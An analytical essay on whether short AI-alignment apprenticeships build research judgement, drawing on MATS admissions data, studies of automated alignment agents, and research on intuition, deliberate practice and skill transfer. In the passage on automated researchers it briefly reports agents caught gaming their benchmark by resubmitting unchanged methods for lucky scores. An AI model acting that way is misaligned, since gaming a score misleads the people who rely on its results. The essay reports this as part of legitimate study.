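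A test of research judgement would help show whether apprentices gain it. MATS uses one in admissions, and an analysis of its data gives a rough idea of how well the test works. The source, MATS (2026), needs some caution because it is an unsigned, machine-generated set of reports on the programme's applicants from May 2026, and one of its headline claims conflicts with its own figures.

In the taste test, applicants assess a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* examines whether the scores of 393 people who took the test for the summer 2026 cohort predicted which of them at least one stream would rank. It reports an AUC of 0.634, with a plausible range of 0.570 to 0.694. This means that a randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher taste score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63 times in 100. That is a modest result,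 since a coin toss would get 50 and a perfect test would get 100.

Mentors ranked 47 per cent of the applicants who got the top grade, compared with 12 per cent of those who got the lowest. A score based mainly on applicants' CVs did about as well as the taste test, with an AUC of 0.624. But the correlation between the two scores was only 0.03, so an applicant's CV score was almost no help in predicting how she would do on the taste test.

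Two problems weaken the case that the test detects judgement that CVs miss. First, MATS had already used the CV score to decide who reached this stage, and removing the low scorers tends to shrink a correlation. Second, mentors seem to have seen the taste scores. According to the analysis, 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI scored as high as the top group, yet mentors ranked only three of them. If mentors used the scores when they ranked people, the test would predict their rankings even if it measured nothing of value.

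By contrast, the coding test predicted admission with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78, but across three cohorts its scores had almost no correlation with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. This is consistent with coding being useful, because mentors rate only the fellows who got in, and most of those could already code well. Height is similarly a poor guide to who is best among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall.

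The ratings are a crude measure. Mentors score fellows on several dimensions, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in scores. A mentor who likes a fellow's work apparently gives her higher scores on every dimension.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined coding scores, education and other information from applications. Together, these features explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. (The text beside these figures gives "<25%", which is the conflict mentioned above.) Even the higher figures overstate how well applications predict ratings. The analysis used at least seven features for each of the two later cohorts, and in groups that small, seven meaningless features would explain about a tenth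 of the variation by chance.

At the time of the analysis, no mentor had yet rated anyone from the cohort that took the taste test. The only evidence for the test was that its results agreed somewhat with mentors' choices of whom to work with, and those choices don't measure research success. A mentor may well prefer an applicant who shares his view of what is promising, and that view may be wrong.

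Experienced researchers don't agree much about what is promising either. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton recruited ten researchers from MATS and Constellation with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for empirical safety projects, and four researchers scored each one. When two proposals answered the same question, the researchers agreed on which was better 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance.

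The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again. When a researcher now reported strong confidence in a comparison, researchers outside that discussion agreed 68 per cent of the time. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons met that condition, and agreement across all 353 was still 49 per cent. Agreement reached 83 per cent on the 19 confident comparisons where the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

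These researchers could often recognise a large difference in quality but not a small one. This may be partly because the same model wrote all the proposals, and many of them may have been about equally good. Still, the result bears on the first premise. An apprentice who asks a mentor which of two reasonable projects to pick is getting unreliable feedback, since a different mentor might well have given her the opposite answer. The researchers also never ran the projects, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

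### What people still have to do

AI systems can already do much of the work that apprentices traditionally learn first. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that find new ways to train misbehaviour out of models. Chen did this research as a fellow in Anthropic's programme.

The agents, which run on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each read a shared literature survey, proposed a training method and wrote it up. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that had clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could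 read each other's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, as the paper acknowledges, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

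Another comparison bears more directly on research taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. An agent that can try well over a hundred methods in two days gains little from someone who can guess the right one at the start.

This depends on having a score to improve. People had chosen the ten failures and the benchmarks, and the paper contrasts these tasks with harder ones, such as eliciting latent knowledge, which have no reliable score. Even on the tasks with benchmarks, the monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance.

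In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions with no fixed score. They gave agents the central questions from two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the ones the original authors had started with. But the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

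Most of the failures came from poor judgement. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other had to design a way to detect when a model's data had changed. It tested six hand-picked signals, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed. An AI reviewer pointed out that this didn't rule out other signals, and one of the human authors made much the same criticism. The agent had the budget to start again, but it mostly added caveats and narrowed its claims. A rerun of this project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in similar ways.

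Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But the contrast with the Anthropic agents makes sense. Those agents could see from the score when a method had failed, while the agents that wrote these papers had to decide for themselves whether a result was good enough and what to do if it wasn't.

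With newer models, even designing tests is no longer safely a human strength, at least when feedback is quick. In TasteVal, the AI model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the same eight problems to 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared the model with the best human attempt at each. The best human attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn selected problems that were easy to check, so the study did not test the ability to choose a problem.

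Models are much worse at choosing between research directions when the deciding evidence comes late. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 502 points in past AI projects where two directions were available and later work showed which was better. The models had to choose without seeing that later work. They averaged 62.3 per cent when a decisive fact was already visible, but only 21.0 per cent when the evidence appeared after considerable further work. Guessing would score 25 per cent, because a model had to choose correctly with the options in both orders. Letting two of the models reason for longer didn't help. Some of these outcomes may have been impossible for anyone to foresee, so the low scores don't show that people would do better.

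The evidence on choosing what to study is more mixed. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models read recent papers and propose follow-up experiments, then had other AI agents run them all. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. But only about 5 per cent opened a new direction, and the evidence didn't show that a model's top-ranked experiment was any better than the one it had written down first. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers in the same areas published the following year. The models often matched the general direction of that work but rarely its concrete approach. Matching the field would be a doubtful sign of taste for the hard parts of alignment anyway, since critics think most of the field is working on the wrong things.

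Quick feedback makes a skill easy for an apprentice to learn, but it also seems to make the skill easy to automate. This is a problem for a programme whose graduates can mainly run experiments and improve scores. However, automation could help the second premise. If agents write the code and run the experiments, an apprentice might take four or five ideas from first guess to result in one summer, and finally get some practice at choosing problems. This would work only if the programme let her choose them and she read the results herself, including those an agent had already written up as a success.

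## When practice with feedback produces sound judgement

The case for short projects assumes that people's judgement improves as they see more outcomes. This clearly happens in some professions but not in others. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care have noticed that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. But when Philip Tetlock studied experts who made long-term forecasts of political and economic events, he found that they did no better than untrained people who read newspapers.

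### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) tries to explain why intuitive judgement is reliable in some cases and not in others. Gary Klein had spent years studying fire commanders whose quick decisions usually worked. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, beginning with his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident in them. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about most things but found that they mostly agreed.

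Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition. A nurse who spots an infection sees something that resembles earlier cases, and her memory supplies the answer. This works only if the environment is regular, meaning that it contains signs that reliably indicate what will happen next. The person must also have had a chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Infections do produce early signs, and the nurse soon finds out whether she was right. Long-term politics depends on too many accidents, so Kahneman and Klein think political forecasters had an impossible task.

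Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Robin Hogarth, the psychologist who distinguished kind from wicked learning environments, gives the example of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease. His confidence grew with each patient who fell ill. Hogarth's example of a kind environment is weather forecasting, according to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015).

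A later paper, which Brooker (2019) quotes in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, distinguishes the setting where people learn something from the setting where they apply it. An environment is wicked if these settings don't match, even when the feedback during learning is excellent. This is the general form of the critics' worry about apprenticeships, since apprentices learn on today's models and the hard parts of alignment concern much more capable ones.

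People can't tell by introspection which kind of intuition they have, because a wrong hunch comes to mind as easily as a right one and feels much the same. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise anyone deciding whether to trust an expert to ignore the expert's confidence and ask whether the environment is regular and whether the expert has had a chance to learn it.

Practice with feedback can produce sound judgement in one task but not in another task of the same job. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found expertise among chess masters, test pilots, physicists and mathematicians, and poor performance among stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and people who select personnel. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be very good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this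 *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule in most professions. If they are right, one has to ask separately about each kind of judgement an apprenticeship might build.

### Deliberate practice

Experience alone may not be enough, even in a regular environment. In 1993, the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues argued that experts owe their skill largely to *deliberate practice*. They had asked violinists at a music academy how much they had practised each year. By age 20, the best group had practised for an average of more than 10,000 hours, compared with about 7,800 for the good violinists and 4,600 for the least accomplished.

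Ericsson meant something quite specific by the term. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, give four criteria:

1. A well-qualified teacher trains the student individually and picks methods known to work.
2. The teacher explains a goal that the student can hold in mind while practising.
3. The exercise gives immediate feedback on each attempt.
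4. The student can try again, with changes, until she gets close to the goal.

*Purposeful practice* means working alone to improve a particular skill, while *naïve practice* means merely playing the game or doing the job. The difference matters because hours on the job can add very little skill. In one study, expert pianists in their fifties and sixties had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours, compared with 17,927 for young experts, but the older experts played no better. Most of their extra hours had gone into maintaining the skill they already had.

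A violin student at a music academy sees her teacher for about an hour a week and practises alone in between. A MATS fellow gets about as much time with her mentor. But the violin teacher chooses exercises to improve the student, while the mentor usually suggests the next experiment to advance the paper. Violin teachers can also draw on centuries of experience of what works, and nobody has anything comparable for alignment. By Ericsson's criteria, most of what an apprentice does is purposeful practice at best, and much of it is ordinary work rather than practice.

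How much deliberate practice matters is itself in dispute. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants. The average correlation between hours of practice and performance was 0.35. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that goes along with differences in practice, which here is 12 per cent. It varied a lot between fields:

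| Field | Variance in performance explained by practice |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | Less than 1% |

The last row is weak evidence against training researchers by practice, because it rests on seven results from 321 programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers, none of whom did research. Sorting the activities by predictability is more useful. Practice explained 24 per cent of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 per cent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 per cent in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in the air. This fits Kahneman and Klein's condition that the environment must be regular.

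Ericsson and Harwell replied that hardly any of these studies had measured deliberate practice. Some had counted hours spent in lectures, and one had counted hours spent watching sport on television. When they excluded the studies that failed their criteria, practice explained 29 per cent of the variance, or 61 per cent after correcting for measurement error. (People remember their past practice badly, which makes any real correlation look weaker.) But the critics' broad definition is close to one in the 1993 paper, which they quote in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* as saying that deliberate practice "includes activities that have been specially designed to improve the current level of performance". Ericsson (2020) answers in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* that his criteria were already in the original paper.

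This dispute matters little for apprenticeships, because none of these percentages measures how much a beginner gains from practising. They only compare people who practised more with people who practised less. If every violinist had practised for 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though they would owe most of their skill to it. Both sides also agree that the kind of practice matters. The premise that more outcomes mean better judgement therefore holds only if the outcomes come from a reasonably predictable activity and the learner uses them to correct mistakes.

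### Counting the outcomes

If an experiment takes two working days, including writing the code and looking at the results, an apprentice sees about 30 outcomes in a 12-week programme. But she learns only once whether she chose a good project, and she gets no feedback on whether her line of work bears on AI far more capable than people.

Thirty experiments are enough for a researcher to learn something about her own judgement. Suppose she writes down a prediction before each one and is usually about 80 per cent sure, but only 18 of the 30 predictions come true. Someone who was right 80 per cent of the time would do that badly in roughly one programme out of a hundred, so she can be fairly certain that she is overconfident and start to look for the reason.

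If she was also 80 per cent sure her project would work out and it doesn't, she has learned almost nothing about how well she chooses projects, because people whose confidence is exactly right would still see this happen one time in five. She would need nearly seven years to collect 30 project outcomes at 12 weeks each.

The figure of 30 is generous because the experiments in one project share data and code. If her probe actually tracks sentence length, that one flaw can spoil ten experiments in a row, and each will seem to confirm the last. She is then much like the physician with the unwashed hands. How reliable her results are depends on how well she and her mentor check them.

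An apprentice sees only one outcome from her own choice of project, but a programme could give her more to learn from. Kahneman and Klein credit fire commanders with learning from fires they only imagined or discussed with colleagues. Similarly, an apprentice in a cohort of 120 could write down in week three which of the other projects she expects to succeed, then check at the final symposium. This would take an afternoon and give her dozens of outcomes. They would teach her which projects produce results in three months, but not necessarily which are worth doing.

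It's harder to do anything about the zero. New models appear every few months, so she can at least check whether her probe still works on each one. If it works for several generations, that is some evidence that it will keep working. But each test still requires known correct answers to compare the probe's results against. And if Soares is right about the sharp left turn, a researcher who had seen a method work for five generations would be more confident in it than ever just before it failed.

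So a programme of this length can train people to design and read experiments, but it gives them very little practice at choosing projects and no feedback on their judgements about what matters for much more capable AI. There may be no regularities to learn in that last area, or there may be many that nobody has yet been able to observe. An apprentice can't tell which is true, and she can't learn from outcomes in either case.

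### How confidence spreads

Training apprentices only in experiments is a problem mainly if they don't realize that they are untrained in the rest. Kahneman doubts that people keep the two apart. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on short-term questions, and it often supports their confidence. On long-term questions, feedback on their failures is late, rare and ambiguous. They end up overconfident about the long term, and the people who rely on them can't easily see where their expertise ends.

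This could happen to a researcher who has correctly predicted the results of most of her experiments for two years, and whose colleagues have noticed. A funder asks her whether probes will still work on systems much smarter than people. She thinks of an answer at once, and it feels just like her predictions about experiments. The funder can't tell the difference any better than she can, so he records her answer as expert opinion.

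Klein's experts, such as weather forecasters and engineers, tend to refuse when asked for a judgement outside their field. Kahneman and Klein suggest that people learn the limits of their expertise in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Two years of failed predictions might well make an apprentice humbler about everything, including questions she has never had feedback on. But while alignment research gives clear feedback on experiments, a researcher faces no direct consequences for a wrong opinion about superintelligence, at least for now. I expect some apprentices to be humble about such questions and others to be overconfident, and no study of apprentices settles which is more common.

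The same conditions apply to the critics. Someone who has thought about the hard parts for ten years has had no more feedback from superhuman AI than the apprentice has. Soares may be right that most current research misses the point, but his confidence is not evidence that he is. Both his position and the defenders' have to be judged on their arguments.

### Feedback in conceptual research

Conceptual researchers could object that this count leaves out the feedback they get, some of which arrives faster than experimental results. Shanteau's list of real experts includes mathematicians, who rarely run experiments.

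A failed proof gives quick and very accurate feedback, since there is seldom much to argue about once somebody has found the gap. But a proof only settles whether the conclusion follows from the definitions. If a theorist's definition of "honest" leaves out something people care about, a flawless proof about honest reporters won't reveal the omission.

Counterexamples test the definitions and proposals themselves. In the vault problem, a researcher proposes a way to train the reporter, then tries to imagine a predictor that would defeat it. She could easily do this 30 times in twelve weeks, so conceptual work can produce as many outcomes as experiments, and these outcomes bear directly on a hard part of alignment. But nearly all of them are failures. She never learns that a proposal works, because one that survives may still have a cleverer counterexample that she hasn't found. She could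 become very good at breaking proposals without getting any better at finding one that holds. And when the counterexample is an imaginary AI, nobody knows whether a real one would ever be built that way.

Known cases are the quickest check. Anyone who defines a person's values as whatever that person chooses can see at once that the definition gives the wrong answer for a smoker who wants to quit. A theory of which information survives in a gas has to pick out the quantities physicists already know are right. But there are few such cases and everyone knows them in advance, so a theorist can patch her theory until it fits them all, just as a probe can score perfectly on its training questions. A case she hadn't thought of when she built the theory is a much better test.

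A good critic can supply such cases, usually within days or weeks, as ARC did for the entrants in its contest. The accuracy of the feedback depends on the critic, who may share the theorist's assumptions or reject an idea because it is unfamiliar. In the *TASTE* study, experienced researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better barely more often than chance. Those were overall verdicts, though, whereas a theorist can check a specific counterexample for herself.

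Conceptual work gives some useful feedback, so it can train people to notice when an argument fails, much as experiments train them to notice when a result is wrong. But neither gives feedback on whether an idea that has survived every objection and test so far would work on a system far more capable than people.

### Puzzles with one attempt

Researchers can also practise on problems that have known answers and resemble the hard parts in one respect. Wentworth and Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong, have both designed exercises of this sort. Arnold's *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024) describes one that uses *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game whose players normally learn how a level works by moving things around. Participants had to write a complete plan before they touched anything, estimate how likely it was to work, and try to get it right the first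 time.

Arnold reports that three junior alignment researchers each decided the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption held, gave that assumption a probability of about 70 per cent, and failed. Each then found another assumption they thought had to be true, and was about 70 per cent sure of that one as well. Arnold counted nine such predictions, and all were wrong, although about six should have been right at that level of confidence.

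They mistakenly treated "I can't see another way" as evidence that the way they could see would work. A researcher could easily do the same with a plan for training a more capable successor, where she might not get a second attempt. The exercise gives prompt, accurate feedback on a habit that ordinary research might not expose for years. But this is Arnold's own account of three people, with no comparison group, and designers of puzzle games try to mislead players. The account is decent evidence that researchers make this mistake, but much weaker evidence that practice with puzzles would stop them from making it in their work.

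### Learning when an AI does part of the work

AI agents could raise the 30 experiments to 100. Whether the apprentice would learn more from them depends on what she still does herself.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with programmers. Shen did the work as an Anthropic fellow, so it is also an example of what apprentices produce. They recruited 52 people who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with the library, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding errors.

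The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is about 15 per cent of the total, although the paper gives it as 17. The assistant group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The score gap was largest on finding errors. The people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

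Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four people simply had it write the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent. Seven asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions.

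Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger trials with simpler tasks. In one, people practised fraction problems with or without an AI that would give them the answer, then solved three problems alone. The AI group solved 57 per cent and the other group 74 per cent. But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who did badly during practice, and weak participants with an AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. When they repeated the trial and screened people with a test before practice instead, the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 per cent and the other group 77 per cent. The AI group was also slightly more likely to skip problems, but in the repeat that difference could easily have been chance.

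Trial results vary. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised people's scores when they later worked without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, a small to moderate gain. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mainly asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

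These trials all involved short lessons rather than research. An apprentice who will always have agents may not need to remember how a library works, but she does need to find errors, because an agent's mistaken result can look just like a good one. Finding errors was the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's trial. If she predicts each result and looks at the raw data before reading the agent's summary, 100 experiments run with agents could well teach her more than 30 run by hand. But if she reads only the summaries, she may finish the summer with a longer paper and less judgement than if she had run the 30 herself.

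## Whether skill carries over to a different kind of problem

Suppose that after two years of interpretability work, an apprentice designs clean tests and rarely misinterprets a probe's results. She then turns to a hard part of alignment, defining what it means for an AI to accept correction. An AI that ignores its off switch clearly doesn't accept correction. It is less clear whether an AI accepts correction if it would obey the switch but has talked its owners out of ever wanting to press it. A definition has to settle cases like this, and training another probe won't settle them. The case for short projects depends on some of her skill carrying over to this kind of problem.

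Psychologists call the use of a learned skill in a new situation *transfer*. Transfer is *near* when the new problem resembles the old one and *far* when it differs in subject, setting or form. Someone who can make spaghetti Bolognese can probably manage chicken pasta, which is near transfer. Schools that taught Latin to make pupils better at mathematics were hoping for far transfer.

### Two moves compared

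Researchers have argued for a century about whether far transfer happens. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame the lack of progress on a failure to say what "far" means. Dinsmore (2014) cites a review that found many educational studies from 2003 to 2009 did not define transfer. Barnett and Ceci propose nine dimensions, three describing what a person carries over and six describing how the new context differs from the old one. The table compares two moves the apprentice could make on these dimensions.

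| Dimension | To another interpretability project | To defining what it means to accept correction |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | The same procedure: train a probe and check it | At most a general principle, such as looking for a case where two explanations disagree |
| Change in performance | She works faster and makes fewer mistakes | She has to approach the problem differently |
| Memory demands | The project tells her which skills to use | She has to notice that something she knows applies |
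| Knowledge domain | Machine learning both times | From machine learning to philosophy and mathematics |
| Physical context | The same office | Quite possibly the same office |
| Temporal context | Weeks later | Perhaps years later |
| Functional context | Another paper with a measured result | A definition that other researchers can build on |
| Social context | A mentor and a cohort | Often one or two colleagues |
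| Modality | Code and plots | Written arguments and proofs |

Another interpretability project is near on every row, while the definition is far on almost all of them. The row on memory demands is easy to overlook. The AI with the off switch may be behaving well because it accepts correction or because it has made sure nobody will try to correct it. Her probe's good score also has two possible explanations. The same principle applies to both cases, but nobody will point this out to her.

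Barnett and Ceci think it is a mistake to look for a single number for how much far transfer occurs. They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but nobody has tested the conditions that matter for many important questions. It therefore helps to ask how much the test in each study differed from the training.

### Rectangles, chess and music

Woodworth and Thorndike (1901), in *The influence of improvement in one mental function*, tested six people on skills such as judging size by eye. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. They got much better at this, but with one exception they improved less on other shapes than on similar ones, and some people showed no improvement on the tests. Woodworth and Thorndike concluded that practice at one task improves performance on another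 only to the extent that the two share identical elements.

The exception was a person who had noticed a tendency to guess too low during training and allowed for it when judging other shapes. Woodworth and Thorndike counted that habit as an element the tasks shared. An apprentice who discovers that she is overconfident about her experiments might similarly learn to discount her confidence in a definition, although the two tasks otherwise have little in common.

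Later studies tested whether demanding activities make children better at other things. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and training in working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a short time. Children who took part did better on other mental and school tests than children who didn't, by 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory.

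The gains shrank in better experiments. Some studies compared the trained children with children who did nothing special. Others used an *active control group*, whose members did some other new activity, because children may try harder after any exciting new activity. Against active control groups, the gain from music fell from 0.25 standard deviations to 0.03, and the gain from working-memory training fell from 0.18 to 0.05. Only one of the chess studies had an active control group, and it found a gain of 0.10. By contrast, working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, which is near transfer, by about 0.45 standard deviations with either kind of control group.

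Bigand and Tillmann (2022) dispute a later version of the result for music. In *Near and far transfer*, they argue that the original analysis left out near-transfer effects for the music groups but kept them for the control groups. When they reanalysed the data, they found a gain of 0.23 standard deviations, which is small even if they are right.

Defenders of apprenticeships expect an apprentice to carry over particular habits, such as doubting a good result, to another problem in alignment. Few claim that experiments make a person a better thinker in general, which is the claim these results cast doubt on. Two problems in alignment are also more alike than chess and arithmetic, and adults who spend months in a research field learn differently from children who take lessons. But in another analysis that Sala and Gobet report, chess players scored half a standard deviation above other people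 on tests of mental ability, though there is little evidence that chess lessons make anyone smarter. Clever people seem more likely to take up chess and do well at it. Similarly, a former fellow who does well on a hard part of alignment may have been able to do so before she applied.

### What graduate students carry into everyday life

The best evidence for apprenticeships comes from people who spent years in a field. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) tested the reasoning of 396 new graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan, then retested 206 of them two years later with another version of the test. It also compared the new students with third-year students.

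Many of the questions concerned ordinary life. In one, students were told that after two weeks of the baseball season the leading batter usually has an average of about .450, yet nobody has finished a season that high. They had to recognise that the early average may be a fluke. In another, a mayor credits his police chief with a 12 per cent fall in crime. The reply that most weakens his claim is that crime fell by 18 per cent in the two nearest cities of similar size.

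Psychology students improved a great deal on such questions, medical students improved moderately, and law and chemistry students showed no significant improvement. The test statistics imply that third-year psychology students scored about 1.3 standard deviations above first-years, and third-year medical students about 0.5 above. Familiarity with the test doesn't seem to explain this, because another 129 medical students who took it twice, about six weeks apart, did no better the second time.

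Lehman and colleagues repeated the comparison with psychology and chemistry students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the social branches of psychology, first-years got 40.5 per cent right and third-years got 64.2 per cent, after adjusting for admission scores. There were only 17 first-years and 15 third-years in this comparison. Chemistry students and psychology students in laboratory fields such as learning and physiology showed no significant change.

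Lehman and colleagues' explanation is that psychologists and doctors constantly deal with chance and with causes that are hard to separate, while the first years of a chemistry degree rarely require either. They add that social psychologists practice applying these rules to everyday events daily. The gap between the two kinds of psychologist was indeed largest on the everyday questions.

An apprentice who spends months looking for flaws like sentence length will probably get better at spotting them elsewhere, including in arguments about advanced AI. But the chemists also had two years of scientific training, and it didn't help them with problems that needed different rules. So what an apprentice can carry over depends on which rules a hard part of alignment requires. She already practises looking for cases where two explanations predict different results, but she may never have tried to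 work out what a definition implies for an AI that nobody has built.

The students in this research had chosen their own fields, so some of the difference could come from the kind of person who chooses psychology. Experiments with random assignment give some reassurance. Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990), in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, randomly assigned people to a brief training in the cost-benefit rules of economics. The training changed how they reasoned about everyday choices and what they reported doing. One such rule is to ignore costs you can't recover, which a researcher needs to do when deciding whether to drop a failing project.

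### What scientists share across specialities

Schunn and Anderson (1999) tested research skills more directly in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*. They asked 4 psychologists who studied memory, 6 who studied social behaviour or child development, and 30 undergraduates to find out why people remember things better when they spread out their study. Participants were given two possible theories and had up to 40 minutes. They designed experiments on a computer by setting six variables, predicted the outcomes, saw simulated results and tried again.

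All ten academics mentioned the theories while designing their first experiment. Among the undergraduates, 64 per cent of those with higher mathematics scores mentioned a theory while designing any experiment, but only 6 per cent of the rest did. The academics also chose sensible values for their variables and rarely mistook noise for an effect. None of the academics justified a conclusion about a theory purely from their own opinion, but more than a third of the undergraduates did so for at least one theory, although they had just run experiments on it.

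The social and developmental psychologists did as well as the memory researchers on these general skills. But the memory researchers also knew useful facts about memory, such as which kinds of memory test tend to give different results. All four memory researchers worked out that one of the theories was wrong, while far fewer of the other participants did. The social and developmental psychologists often missed the answer even though their research skills had carried over.

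This supports the defenders' third premise as it applies to designing tests and interpreting results. It provides little evidence about the rest of judgement, because Schunn and Anderson gave participants the question and the theories, and note that they didn't test how people develop research questions or propose theories. A comparison of four people with six could also easily miss a real difference. The social and developmental psychologists had held their doctorates for 13 years on average, much longer than a summer apprenticeship.

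An older study that Schunn and Anderson describe comes closer to a hard part of alignment, because the problem had no agreed method for solving it. In 1983, Voss, Tyler and Yengo asked people to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to raise crop production. Political scientists, including those who specialised in other regions such as Latin America, spent a long time working out what kind of problem it was. Only the experts on the Soviet Union supported their solutions with long chains of argument. Chemistry professors did no better than undergraduates. Both groups spent little time working out what the problem was and proposed many concrete solutions.

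An apprentice who starts to define what it means for an AI to accept correction could resemble either the Latin America specialist or the chemist. If experimental and conceptual alignment work belong to one field, she should at least be good at framing the problem. If they are separate fields, she may propose fixes without framing the problem first. She is probably somewhere in between, because she knows far more about AI than the chemists knew about Soviet farms, but her training has given her little practice at working out what a question means.

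### Learning faster on the new problem

These studies mostly tested what people could do right away. The apprentice will almost certainly do badly in her first week of working on the definition, as most people would. How well she does after six months may matter more.

*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* reports that some researchers struggle to find transfer while others find it everywhere. This could be because they look for different things. In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), Bransford and Schwartz argued that the usual measures of transfer are too narrow and proposed an alternative, *preparation for future learning*. Unlike an ordinary test, which allows no help, a test of this kind gives people resources and time and measures how well they learn something new.

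In a talk on the idea, Schwartz uses the example of asking people at Harvard and at a high school what causes the seasons. Both groups might do badly if they had to answer on the spot, but their answers could be very different if they had a day to find out. Woodworth and Thorndike had noticed the same gap in their own experiments, which showed whether practice made people better at another task but not whether it helped them improve at that task faster.

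This is the most plausible form of the defenders' claim. Two years of experiments may teach an apprentice to read papers critically, ask for help early and drop an idea when it fails, which would all help her learn a new subject. But these habits only help if there is something to learn from, and nobody can look up what it means for an AI to accept correction the way they can look up facts about the seasons. She can study the definitions other people have tried and why they failed, but after that, learning faster gives her less of an advantage.

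The claim also needs a deadline, because if she has made no progress after a year, a defender can always say that she is still learning. Anyone who makes the claim should say in advance how much better than a complete newcomer she should be, and by when.

### Routine and adaptive experts

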